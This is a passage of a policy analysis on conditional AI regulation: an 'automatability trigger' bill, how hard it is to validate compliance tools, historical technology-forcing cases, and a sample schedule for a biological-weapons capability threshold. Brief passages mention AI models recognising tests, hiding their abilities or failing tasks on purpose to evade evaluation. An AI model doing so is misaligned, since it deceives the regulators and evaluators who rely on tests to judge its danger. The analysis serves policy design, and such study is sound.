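The false negative rate is the share of dangerous models that the tool wrongly clears, so measuring it requires a collection of models already known to be dangerous. If the tool catches every dangerous model that testers try it on, the arithmetic for rare failures in repeated trials gives these limits, at 95 percent confidence:

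| Dangerous models tested, all caught | The tool could still miss up to |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Verifying the 1 percent limit would therefore require testing the tool on about 300 dangerous models if it missed none, or about 470 if it missed one. A 5 percent limit would still require about 60 with no misses. In April 2026, reporting on the EU's threshold suggested that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if all of them could help a novice make a pathogen, there would be too few to verify the sample bill's 1 percent limit.

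Testers could get more test cases by training variants of one model, but a tool that recognises one variant will probably recognise the others, so the variants would count for much less than independent cases. A government could also have a laboratory train hundreds of different models to be good at engineering pathogens, but the laboratory would then hold a large collection of the kind of model that the bill is meant to keep from spreading.

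The false positive rate is easier to measure because harmless models are plentiful, and false positives matter less. If 200 models a year passed the cost test and two of them were dangerous, a tool with a 1 percent false positive rate would flag about two harmless models along with the two dangerous ones. Experts could examine all four by hand.

The sample clause does not say how confident the Secretary must be in the tool's false negative rate. One Secretary could try the tool on three dangerous models, see no misses and declare the rate to be zero. Another could demand tests on 300 and wait indefinitely. Both could probably call their decision "reasonable discretion", so the 1 percent figure constrains them much less than it appears to.

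### Who would supply the reference answers

Someone must also decide which models are dangerous before anyone can count the tool's mistakes. Under the bill, this depends on what novices can do with a model, so the most direct evidence would come from a trial with people. The 2026 biology trial could not have answered that question even for the models it used, because the interval around its result for a typical task included both no benefit and an improvement well over 50 percent. Any ethical trial must also use harmless substitutes for the real project, so the result may not carry over.

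A larger trial could narrow the interval. If 6.6 percent of novices finish the whole sequence of tasks without AI, as in the earlier trial, a 50 percent improvement would raise the figure to 9.9 percent. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 1,090 people in each group. Classifying 300 models this way would take more than 300,000 novices, even if every model shared one comparison group. Models far above the limit would need much smaller trials, but a tool tested only on those models might fail on models just above the limit.

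Expert judgement would be a cheaper reference, and O'Keefe and Frazier note that current methods already rely heavily on human experts. The tool's measured error rate would then be how often it disagrees with the experts. If the experts misjudge 10 percent of models and the tool disagrees with them on 1 percent, the tool misjudges 9 to 11 percent. The Secretary would also have to choose the experts. Developers know their models best but have an interest in the answer, so a public laboratory or an independent evaluator would be a safer choice.

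Existing compliance tools do an easier job and still fall well short of this accuracy. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reads companies' answers to questionnaires and identifies gaps in their compliance with the AI Act. Across nine AI systems, it had an F1 score of 0.831, compared with 0.533 for the best of the four alternatives tested. F1 combines the share of real gaps a tool finds with the share of its findings that are correct. If both shares were 0.831, the tool would miss about 17 percent of the gaps. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) judged 12 publicly available tools useful for a first orientation but not reliable as compliance mechanisms.

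An automatability trigger would be much easier to apply to paperwork. Experts could check several hundred automatically written transparency reports and count the mistakes. But reporting duties are often cheap already, so firms gain less from waiting for automation. Whether the trigger has been met is hardest to verify for tests of dangerous abilities, where lower costs would help small firms most.

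### Who would build and pay for the tool

Rozenshtein asked why AI companies would build a tool if finishing it would bring a regulation into force. O'Keefe replied that outside firms could build it on existing models, including openly available ones, and that an agreement among developers to withhold it would probably break antitrust law. Frazier added that governments could pay for it.

Public money would probably be essential, because the price cap that protects small developers also limits what the toolmaker can earn. With 200 evaluations a year at $10,000 each, the whole market would be worth $2 million annually, which would not pay for even a small part of the trials needed to validate the tool. The toolmaker would also risk the Secretary never approving the tool. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest remedies including subsidised computing, public data sets and advance market commitments, in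 which a buyer promises to purchase a product that meets a specification before anyone has made it. For the sample bill, the most useful purchase might be the set of reference answers, since every competing toolmaker would need one.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge in a footnote that a widely available tool would also create a danger. Someone who wanted a model that could engineer pathogens could train it repeatedly against the tool, using the results to tell whether the model was improving. The bill requires the tool to be available to all firms the bill covers, so the tool's operator would need to check customers and watch for suspicious patterns of use.

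Developers might train a model until the compliance tool cleared it, without making it safer. Rozenshtein raised this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Frazier was not very worried, because he saw no incentive for firms to change their behaviour. That may be true of a tool that only compiles reports, but under the sample bill a favourable result would let a company release a model it otherwise could not. O'Keefe accepted that the problem was general and left it to legislators to choose measures that are hard to game.

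### If the danger arrives before the tool

The sample clause has no longstop date. In a companion article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), O'Keefe and Frazier admit that the text does not force the Secretary to decide, and that an administration opposed to regulation could delay the bill well beyond what legislators intended. As with the Coast Guard's reserved ballast water standard, no limit applies until an official acts.

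In the interview, Frazier suggested letting the law take effect anyway if no tool appeared within, say, 18 months or three years. The EU's abandoned trigger for high-risk AI had similar fixed deadlines. Under the sample bill, though, a deadline alone would leave firms with a duty that depended on a test nobody could run. Legislators could avoid this by attaching a simpler duty to the deadline, such as securing the weights of every model above the cost threshold until a tool could show which ones were harmless.

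Rozenshtein thought the trigger was worse than the approach of car emission rules, which gave manufacturers a date and left them to find the technology. Frazier conceded that the trigger favours delay, but expected the compliance tools soon. O'Keefe argued that in legislation "the default outcome is nothing happens", so the trigger is firmer than the usual alternative of promising to reconsider the matter later.

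Both authors warn that the trigger may start a rule too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the compliance tools. Their partial answer is that an AI too weak to automate compliance probably poses less risk than one that can, at least where the risk grows with general ability. This is plausible for duties that need only a competent AI assistant. In the sample bill, however, a shortage of known dangerous models and human trials holds up the tool, and a more capable AI would not by itself remove that shortage. A model trained mainly on biological data could also be dangerous without being good at legal work. A recent warning sign came from cybersecurity, where OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in the same month that the study of 12 compliance checkers found them unreliable.

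The proposal appears to have drawn little published criticism beyond Rozenshtein's questions. However, Leicht had criticised conditional AI rules in general in *A Moving Target* in mid-2025. He argued that any condition would be either too vague for firms to plan around, such as an expert panel's verdict, or so specific that developers could train towards the test or hide their models' abilities from it. The sample clause is open to both criticisms because it combines exact figures with an official's discretion. Leicht also doubted that politicians would put effort into a law that does nothing for years, since voters would give them little credit.

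### Building the state's capacity first

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would also hold back strict rules for now, but they want governments to use the time to prepare. They assume that AI could, within ten years, transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody can foresee how, and that a competent regulator takes years to build. They therefore argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparing to act, since even a small chance of improving such a transition would be worth the money.

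Under their programme, developers would first publish what they safely can and report more sensitive matters, such as security measures and internal test results, to a federal office. Winter and Bullock describe the burden of a reporting rule proposed under President Biden as roughly five companies sending an email every few months. Independent auditors would then check companies' plans and whether the companies followed them, and the law would protect employees who report serious dangers even if nobody has broken a law. Governments would also pay for more model evaluations, set voluntary standards for protecting model weights, and recruit experts, perhaps including a reserve corps for emergencies.

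Much of this would help answer the questions the sample bill leaves open. A public evaluation office with access to many models could assemble the reference answers, and its staff could tell a Secretary whether a toolmaker's claims were sound. Winter and Bullock also favour conditional rules as one way to keep regulation flexible, so a legislature could combine the two proposals.

They would let an agency define "frontier model", because figures in statutes go out of date. For example, they say SB 1047's $100 million cost test became more or less obsolete within months, when the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its leading reasoning model. A run at that cost would also fall below the sample bill's $10 million threshold.

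The weakness of their strategy is that it sets no date or condition for moving from preparation to substantive rules. They stress that federal laws are hard to pass, noting that Congress enacted only 27 in 2023. If a danger became clear, a well-informed agency might still have to wait for Congress to authorize a response. O'Keefe and Frazier's trigger reduces that risk by having Congress vote on rules in advance, though the condition for them to take effect may never be met. Broader emergency powers would allow a faster response, but Winter and Bullock deliberately leave them out because governments could abuse them.

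### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to support international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build better AI. The tools to do this do not yet exist. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists.

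Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the letter as a request to prepare mechanisms for later use. He supports that request and would go somewhat further. The letter does not call for a pause, but its signatories argue that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they turned to a government because no company can risk slowing down alone.

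Like O'Keefe and Frazier, the signatories accept that an important kind of control has to wait for better tools. But they ask governments to help build those tools, whereas the sample bill mostly relies on a market to supply them. Their request is also much less definite, with no threshold, date or duty, and a government could fund research for years without agreeing to slow anything down. International pacing would need its own measurements, such as how much of a company's research is done by AI and whether a foreign laboratory is keeping to an agreed limit.

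Governments may not wait for such tools before they intervene. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls had already taken Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use for several weeks. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials decided it had similar capabilities. Those officials acted without a tool shown to be 99 percent accurate, which they could not have done under a law that required one.

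## What separates schedules that take effect from those that are postponed again

Ships switched to low-sulphur fuel on the planned day, but California has rescheduled its strict ballast water limits four times, and the Coast Guard never brought in its own. The table compares these schedules with similar ones.

| Case | What lawmakers deferred | Who reviews | Who must produce the evidence | Default | Fallback date | Outcome |
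|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American car exhaust (1970) | 90 percent cuts for 1975 and 1976 models | EPA, with a National Academy study | carmakers asking for more time | limits start | one year later | catalysts in 1975; two limits five and six years late, one loosened |
| Sulphur in marine fuel | 0.50 percent cap | governments in the IMO | consultants on the official study | cap starts in 2020 | 2025 | started on time |
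| Coast Guard ballast water (2012) | limit up to 1,000 times stricter | Coast Guard | Coast Guard, from manufacturers' approval tests | limit stays suspended | none | never adopted |
| California ballast water (2006) | near-zero limits, then zero | State Lands Commission; legislature decides | the Commission | limits start | none | now due in 2030 and 2040 |
| EU road tests for cars | cuts in the allowance for error | European Commission | its Joint Research Centre | larger allowance stays | none for the last cut | last cut came three years after a review first supported one |
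| EU high-risk AI (2025 proposal) | most duties on providers | European Commission | the Commission and standards bodies | duties start | December 2027 and August 2028 | legislators dropped the trigger and kept the dates |
| Automatability trigger (sample bill) | fines for exporting dangerous models | Secretary of Commerce | toolmakers | rule stays suspended | none | proposal only |

### Patterns in a small set of cases

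Limits took effect much more often when inspectors could measure compliance. Officials could measure car exhaust and the sulphur in ships' fuel, and both limits came into force, although carmakers won extra time. Nobody could verify the strictest ballast water limits, and almost no ship has had to meet them. The instruments in the European road tests were imprecise, but officials could estimate the error and allow for it.

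A default in favour of the limit was not enough by itself to prevent postponement. California's legislators could set any new date, whereas the shipping treaty allowed only 2020 or 2025.

Delay also did less damage where a weaker limit applied in the meantime. American carmakers had to meet interim limits in 1975, whereas most ships in California had no numerical limit for years. However, *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*, a literature review, reports some evidence that gradual tightening leads to small improvements, while strict, disruptive rules lead to more radical inventions.

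None of this proves what causes delay. If a researcher records ten yes-or-no features of six schedules, and each feature is as random as a coin toss, any one feature has a 1 in 32 chance of lining up perfectly with success or with failure. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 27 percent. The cases are also not a random sample, since people write more about deadlines that cause a fight than about those that pass quietly. The features also occur together. The marine fuel cap had a measurable limit, a firm fallback date and refiners who already knew how to make the fuel, so that case alone can't show which mattered most.

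The American car industry is a better comparison because it faced two technology-forcing rules at once, one on crash protection and one on emissions. In 1970 the federal road safety agency ruled that new cars must protect people in a crash without any action on their part, which in practice meant airbags in front seats by July 1973 and in all seats a year later (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*). Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, point out that catalysts arrived in 1975 but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. They attribute the difference to politics and the regulatory process rather than the cost or complexity of the technology. In earlier work they had stressed that the safety agency could postpone its own deadline, whereas EPA needed an Act of Congress for anything beyond a short suspension.

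Lee and colleagues think this explanation assumes too much about the technology. Carmakers had introduced an airbag system by 1973, but that does not show that they and their suppliers had solved all its technical problems. Both explanations may be partly right. A drafter can at least act easily on Gerard and Lave's by not letting the agency extend its own deadline.

### Why a firm might avoid showing that a limit is feasible

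A firm that shows it can meet a strict limit will probably have to meet it. Suppose a firm could spend $10 million on research that would cut its cost of complying from $150 million to $40 million, and the limit would prevent $100 million of harm. A regulator who decides after the research will impose the limit only if complying costs less than $100 million.

| Firm's choice | Its cost if the regulator decides afterwards | Its cost if the limit is certain |
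|---|---|---|
| Does the research | $50 million (limit imposed) | $50 million |
| Does no research | nothing (limit dropped) | $150 million |

If the regulator decides on the limit only after the research, the firm saves $50 million by not doing the research, and the public loses a worthwhile limit. If the limit is certain to take effect, doing the research saves the firm $100 million.

Certainty is hard to promise, because a regulator facing an unprepared firm would have to impose $150 million of costs to prevent $100 million of harm. Fortunately the firm only has to think enforcement likely enough. Let *q* be the chance, in the firm's view, that the limit will start even if it does no research. Research is then the cheaper choice when

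50 < 150*q*, or *q* > 1/3

A manufacturer that had seen California postpone its limits four times could reasonably put *q* below a third. A related result in *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* is that in some settings the best policy is a credible threat to regulate with a probability below one.

Economists developed this argument partly to explain the American exhaust limits. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) models an industry that chooses its research jointly and invests too little, because the regulator cannot commit to a limit and does not know how much the industry could achieve. *Markets Can Solve the Hold-Up Problem* (Gersbach and Glazer) shows that firms may refuse to invest to force the regulator to abandon a proposed rule, and that an emissions tax alone may not stop them.

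Competition can reverse the incentive. If the example included a second, identical firm, the limit would prevent $200 million of harm. If only one firm does the research, the two firms' compliance costs come to $190 million, and the regulator still imposes the limit. If the prepared firm then wins $70 million of profit from its unprepared rival, it finishes $20 million ahead. The rival has the same incentive, so both firms prepare, and each spends $50 million. Both would have saved that money by agreeing not to prepare. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of making this kind of agreement.

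This works only if the rival can't copy the research. Otherwise, the first firm wins no extra business and loses $50 million, so neither firm starts.

Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, analyzed both effects in a fuller model. With a single firm, a regulator who could commit to a limit achieved 98 percent of the largest possible welfare gain, compared with 83 percent for one who could not. With two competing firms, the figures were 100 and 99 percent, so commitment hardly mattered. But when four fifths of each firm's technology leaked to its rival, both stopped innovating. The percentages depend on the values Puller chose for the model, and he says the theory still needs empirical tests.

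His examples suggest that real companies sometimes want stricter rules. DuPont spent more than $400 million on substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, and supported international limits on CFCs while smaller manufacturers were far behind. The oil company Unocal gave California's air regulator research on cleaner petrol without mentioning its pending patents. The state adopted a standard that overlapped with those patents, and courts later let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed its patent. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) also finds that companies obtain stricter standards on their own products by choosing what information to supply. A reviewer therefore has reason to distrust a firm's claim that a limit is easy to meet, as well as a claim that it is impossible.

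Fierce competition between AI developers should encourage them to invent safeguards, but the incentive is weaker if rivals can easily copy one that works, and a regulator would want them to. Developers have even less incentive to invent a better test, because their own model may be the first to fail it.

### Paying the first firm to comply

One remedy, which Gersbach (2002) designed in *How to get firms to invest*, is to tax firms that fail to comply and use the money to subsidize those that do. In the example where research is easy to copy, suppose a firm that skips the research must pay $60 million to a rival that does it. A firm that goes first now makes a $10 million profit, and one that waits while its rival prepares pays the fee on top of the cost of complying. Both firms therefore do the research, and neither pays the fee. However, Breitscheidel and Gersbach found in *Self-Financing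 Environmental Mechanisms* that whether the regulator should announce the subsidy or the tax depends on whether firms compete mainly on quantity or on price.

There is less evidence for rewards in practice. In the early 1990s, 24 American electricity companies offered over $30 million to the manufacturer that could best design and sell a CFC-free refrigerator at least 25 percent more efficient than the 1993 federal standard required. Fourteen manufacturers entered. Whirlpool won with a model that beat the standard by at least 29.7 percent and agreed to supply 250,000 refrigerators, so the prize came to about $120 each. Lee and Conger report in *Market Transformation* that Whirlpool was producing these refrigerators more than 18 months before the ban on CFCs took effect.

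The prize clearly got the product made sooner, although Whirlpool already had many of the technologies in development. It is much less clear whether the prize changed what other manufacturers did. They would not discuss their plans in detail even with the evaluators, partly to protect their position in future negotiations over efficiency standards. BuildingGreen's *Whirlpool Discontinues "Energy-Wise" Refigerators* reports that Whirlpool later stopped selling a nearly identical model outside the areas that had funded the prize. The company blamed poor market acceptance of the model, which was priced at $1,500.

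Relying on outsiders to prove that a limit is feasible is also risky, because the regulated companies may not use what the outsiders build. In the 1960s, California required exhaust controls only once enough developers had shown that their devices worked. According to the Air & Waste Management Association (2009), carmakers used none of the four independently developed devices, and many of the developers left the field because they thought the process was too unreliable to invest in. The same could happen to a company that builds a compliance tool for an automatability trigger if AI developers use their own tools instead.

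The prospect of regulation can still be a strong incentive to invent. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, found that regulation and the anticipation of it did more than public research spending to stimulate the invention of equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from power station exhaust. But power companies had to buy that equipment, whereas no law requires anyone to buy a more sensitive test for dangerous AI abilities.

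### Rules built to be revised

A review clause does little unless someone also gathers evidence for the review. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, use "planned adaptation" for programmes in which officials commit in advance to re-examine a rule from scratch and make a systematic effort to produce new facts for the review.

McCray and colleagues looked at 32 American initiatives for revising existing rules and found only five that qualified. The five covered air pollution limits, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. Six of the rejected cases were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Other programmes were incomplete. The road safety agency, for example, studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case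 in which anyone had used the studies to change a rule.

Health limits for air pollution are the most developed example. Congress required EPA to review them every five years, with outside scientists checking the evidence before policy officials decide. EPA missed that timetable, and some reviews began only after lawsuits and court orders. The system still worked well for airborne particles. Congress paid for ten years of research for the coming reviews. Successive reviews moved the limit from total airborne particles to those under 10 micrometres across, and later to those under 2.5, as studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness.

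All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. In aviation, Congress made the accident investigators independent of the transport department in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners. The Coast Guard, by contrast, reviewed its own postponed standard and decided that it did not need to examine measurement.

McCray and colleagues also noticed that outsiders, usually Congress, had imposed planned adaptation on the agencies. They suspect that agencies and interest groups on both sides find it destabilising, since a firm may prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that keeps changing. This is a real drawback, and for AI it is a reason to schedule revisions on a fixed calendar. Planned adaptation has since spread to newer technologies, and the International Risk Governance Council's *Planning Adaptive Risk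 Regulation Conference Report* (2018) covers its use for driverless cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

### How far AI could move during a review

A five-year cycle suits air pollution because the health effects of a particle do not change while scientists study them. An AI review has to deal with a moving subject. If a measure of capability doubles every *D* months, then after *m* months it has grown by a factor of

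2^(m/D)

Nobody knows what *D* will be. The first row below assumes four months, and the others test slower rates.

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 23 times | 64 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 5.9 times | 11 times |
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |

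Danger may not grow in proportion to the measure. A model that can handle tasks 64 times as long may do far less than 64 times the harm, or may cross from harmless to dangerous in one step. The table does show how quickly evidence can go stale. If a review takes 18 months to judge today's models, the measure could grow 23-fold in that time under the first assumption, or about threefold under the slowest.

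The same formula shows how early preparations have to begin. If safeguards take a year to build, work on them should start when models reach an eighth of the dangerous level on the fast assumption, or half that level on the slow one. A legislature unsure which assumption is right can impose duties early and relax them later, as long as the early duties cost little to comply with.

### When an imperfect test is good enough

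Waiting for an accurate test makes sense only if acting on a poor one would do more harm than good. Suppose 10 percent of new models are dangerous. A test catches 70 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models:

- 100 are dangerous, of which the test catches 70 and misses 30.
- 900 are safe, of which the test wrongly flags 90.

More than half the flagged models are therefore harmless. But suppose the regulator requires extra safeguards for every flagged model, and the safeguards work. Compared with doing nothing, this prevents 70 missed dangers at the price of 90 false alarms. It pays if

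cost of a missed danger ÷ cost of a false alarm > 90 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.3

The loss from missing a danger is the harm it does minus the cost of the safeguards that would have prevented it. For a model that could help someone make a weapon, that loss would surely be far more than 1.3 times the cost of unnecessary safeguards.

The regulator could also ignore the test and require safeguards for every model. That would catch the remaining 30 dangerous models but burden another 810 safe ones, so it is the better policy if a missed danger costs more than 27 times a false alarm (810 ÷ 30). The test is useful between the two figures, and both depend on the assumptions:

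| Dangerous models | Share caught | Acting on the test beats doing nothing above | Safeguards for all beat the test above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 1.3 times | 27 times |
| 1% | 70% | 14 times | 297 times |
| 10% | 20% | 4.5 times | 10 times |

In the last row, the test catches far fewer of the dangerous models, perhaps because models recognise it and hide their abilities. That strengthens the case for putting safeguards on all models instead of only the flagged ones. A poor test is a reason to wait only if false alarms are very expensive or dangerous models are very rare.

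The regulator doesn't need to know the error rates precisely either. If a test caught 21 of 30 models known to be dangerous, its true detection rate could be from about 50 to 85 percent. Even at 50 percent, acting on the test would be worthwhile if a missed danger were more than 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Assembling 30 models known to be dangerous would be hard, and the sample automatability bill would need about 300.

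### Where the comparison with pollution fails

Postponing a pollution limit usually gives engineers more time to reduce an existing harm. Congress's delay of the exhaust limits did not make 1976 cars pollute more, and engineers used the extra years to build better catalysts and oxygen sensors. Carmakers earned nothing from making exhaust dirtier, but AI developers earn money by increasing the abilities that worry lawmakers, so those abilities may grow while the rules are delayed.

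Mistakes are also harder to undo. Once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights, a later law cannot retrieve the copies. Ballast water is a closer parallel than car exhaust, because regulating ballast water later does not remove species that have already settled.

Lawmakers in 1970 also knew that smog existed and roughly what caused it, although a faulty test misled them about nitrogen dioxide. Lawmakers setting limits on AI may be writing them for abilities that no model has yet. Delay would avoid a needless rule if a feared ability never appears, or if defenders use AI to find and repair weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them. A case for delay should explain why the extra time is likely to help defenders more than attackers.

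Technology-forcing also means something different for AI. A developer can meet a capability limit at once by holding its model back, so the law needs to force better safeguards and tests.

### A schedule for one capability threshold

The sketch below applies these points to a threshold for AI help with biological weapons. Every number is illustrative, and months run from the day the law takes effect.

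1. From month 12, nobody may offer a model that more than doubles a novice's chance of success at a fixed set of harmless laboratory tasks, compared with using the internet alone. The limit applies to the model together with its safeguards, unless users can remove them.
2. From month 1, developers whose models cost more than a set sum to train must protect the weights, report their test results and give a public laboratory access.
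3. The same law pays for that laboratory. By month 3 it publishes the test method, including the tasks, the number of participants, the amount of help they get and the treatment of suspected deliberate failure. It also promises a fixed price for any cheaper test that predicts the trial's results.
4. By month 9 a panel independent of both the regulator and the developers answers two questions separately: whether the trial can detect a doubling, and whether developers can keep models below it. The panel disregards claims that the limit is infeasible from any developer that has withheld results.
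5. If the panel is late or cannot decide, the limit starts in month 12 anyway.
6. The regulator may postpone the limit once, to month 18, and only if the panel finds that the trial cannot detect a doubling. The duties in clause 2 continue.
7. When the limit applies, a model counts as over it unless the whole 95 percent interval around its result lies below a doubling.
8. Developers that miss the start date pay a fee, which refunds the testing costs of those that were ready.
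9. Every year the laboratory repeats the trial on the strongest models, and the panel recommends whether to tighten, loosen or end the limit. A new version of the test counts only after the laboratory has tried both versions on the same models. The limit covers every copy on offer, including older models.

Clause 6 deliberately treats the two kinds of feasibility differently. A developer that cannot make its model safe enough can keep it off the market, so its lack of readiness does not justify a delay. A trial's inability to detect a doubling is a better reason for delay, but only for six months, because capability grows almost threefold in that time under the fast assumption. Clause 9 closes the gap in the EU's AI Act that lets a company keep selling an old system.

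A determined legislature could still repeal the date, as California's did. A more serious objection is that, under clause 7, the threshold would cover nearly every leading model. It would have covered even the models in the 2026 biology trial, because the interval around their result extended beyond a doubling. A trial about four times as large, with about 640 participants, would probably have lowered the upper end to about 1.9 and exempted them, but a regulator could not run a trial that size before every release. The law would also certify a dangerous model as safe if the model failed the tasks on purpose.

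On this view, a legislature should drop the threshold and require safeguards for every leading model. Under the first set of assumptions above, that is the better rule if a missed danger is more than about 27 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is worth having only if safeguards are so expensive, or dangerous models so rare, that developers of harmless models need an exemption.
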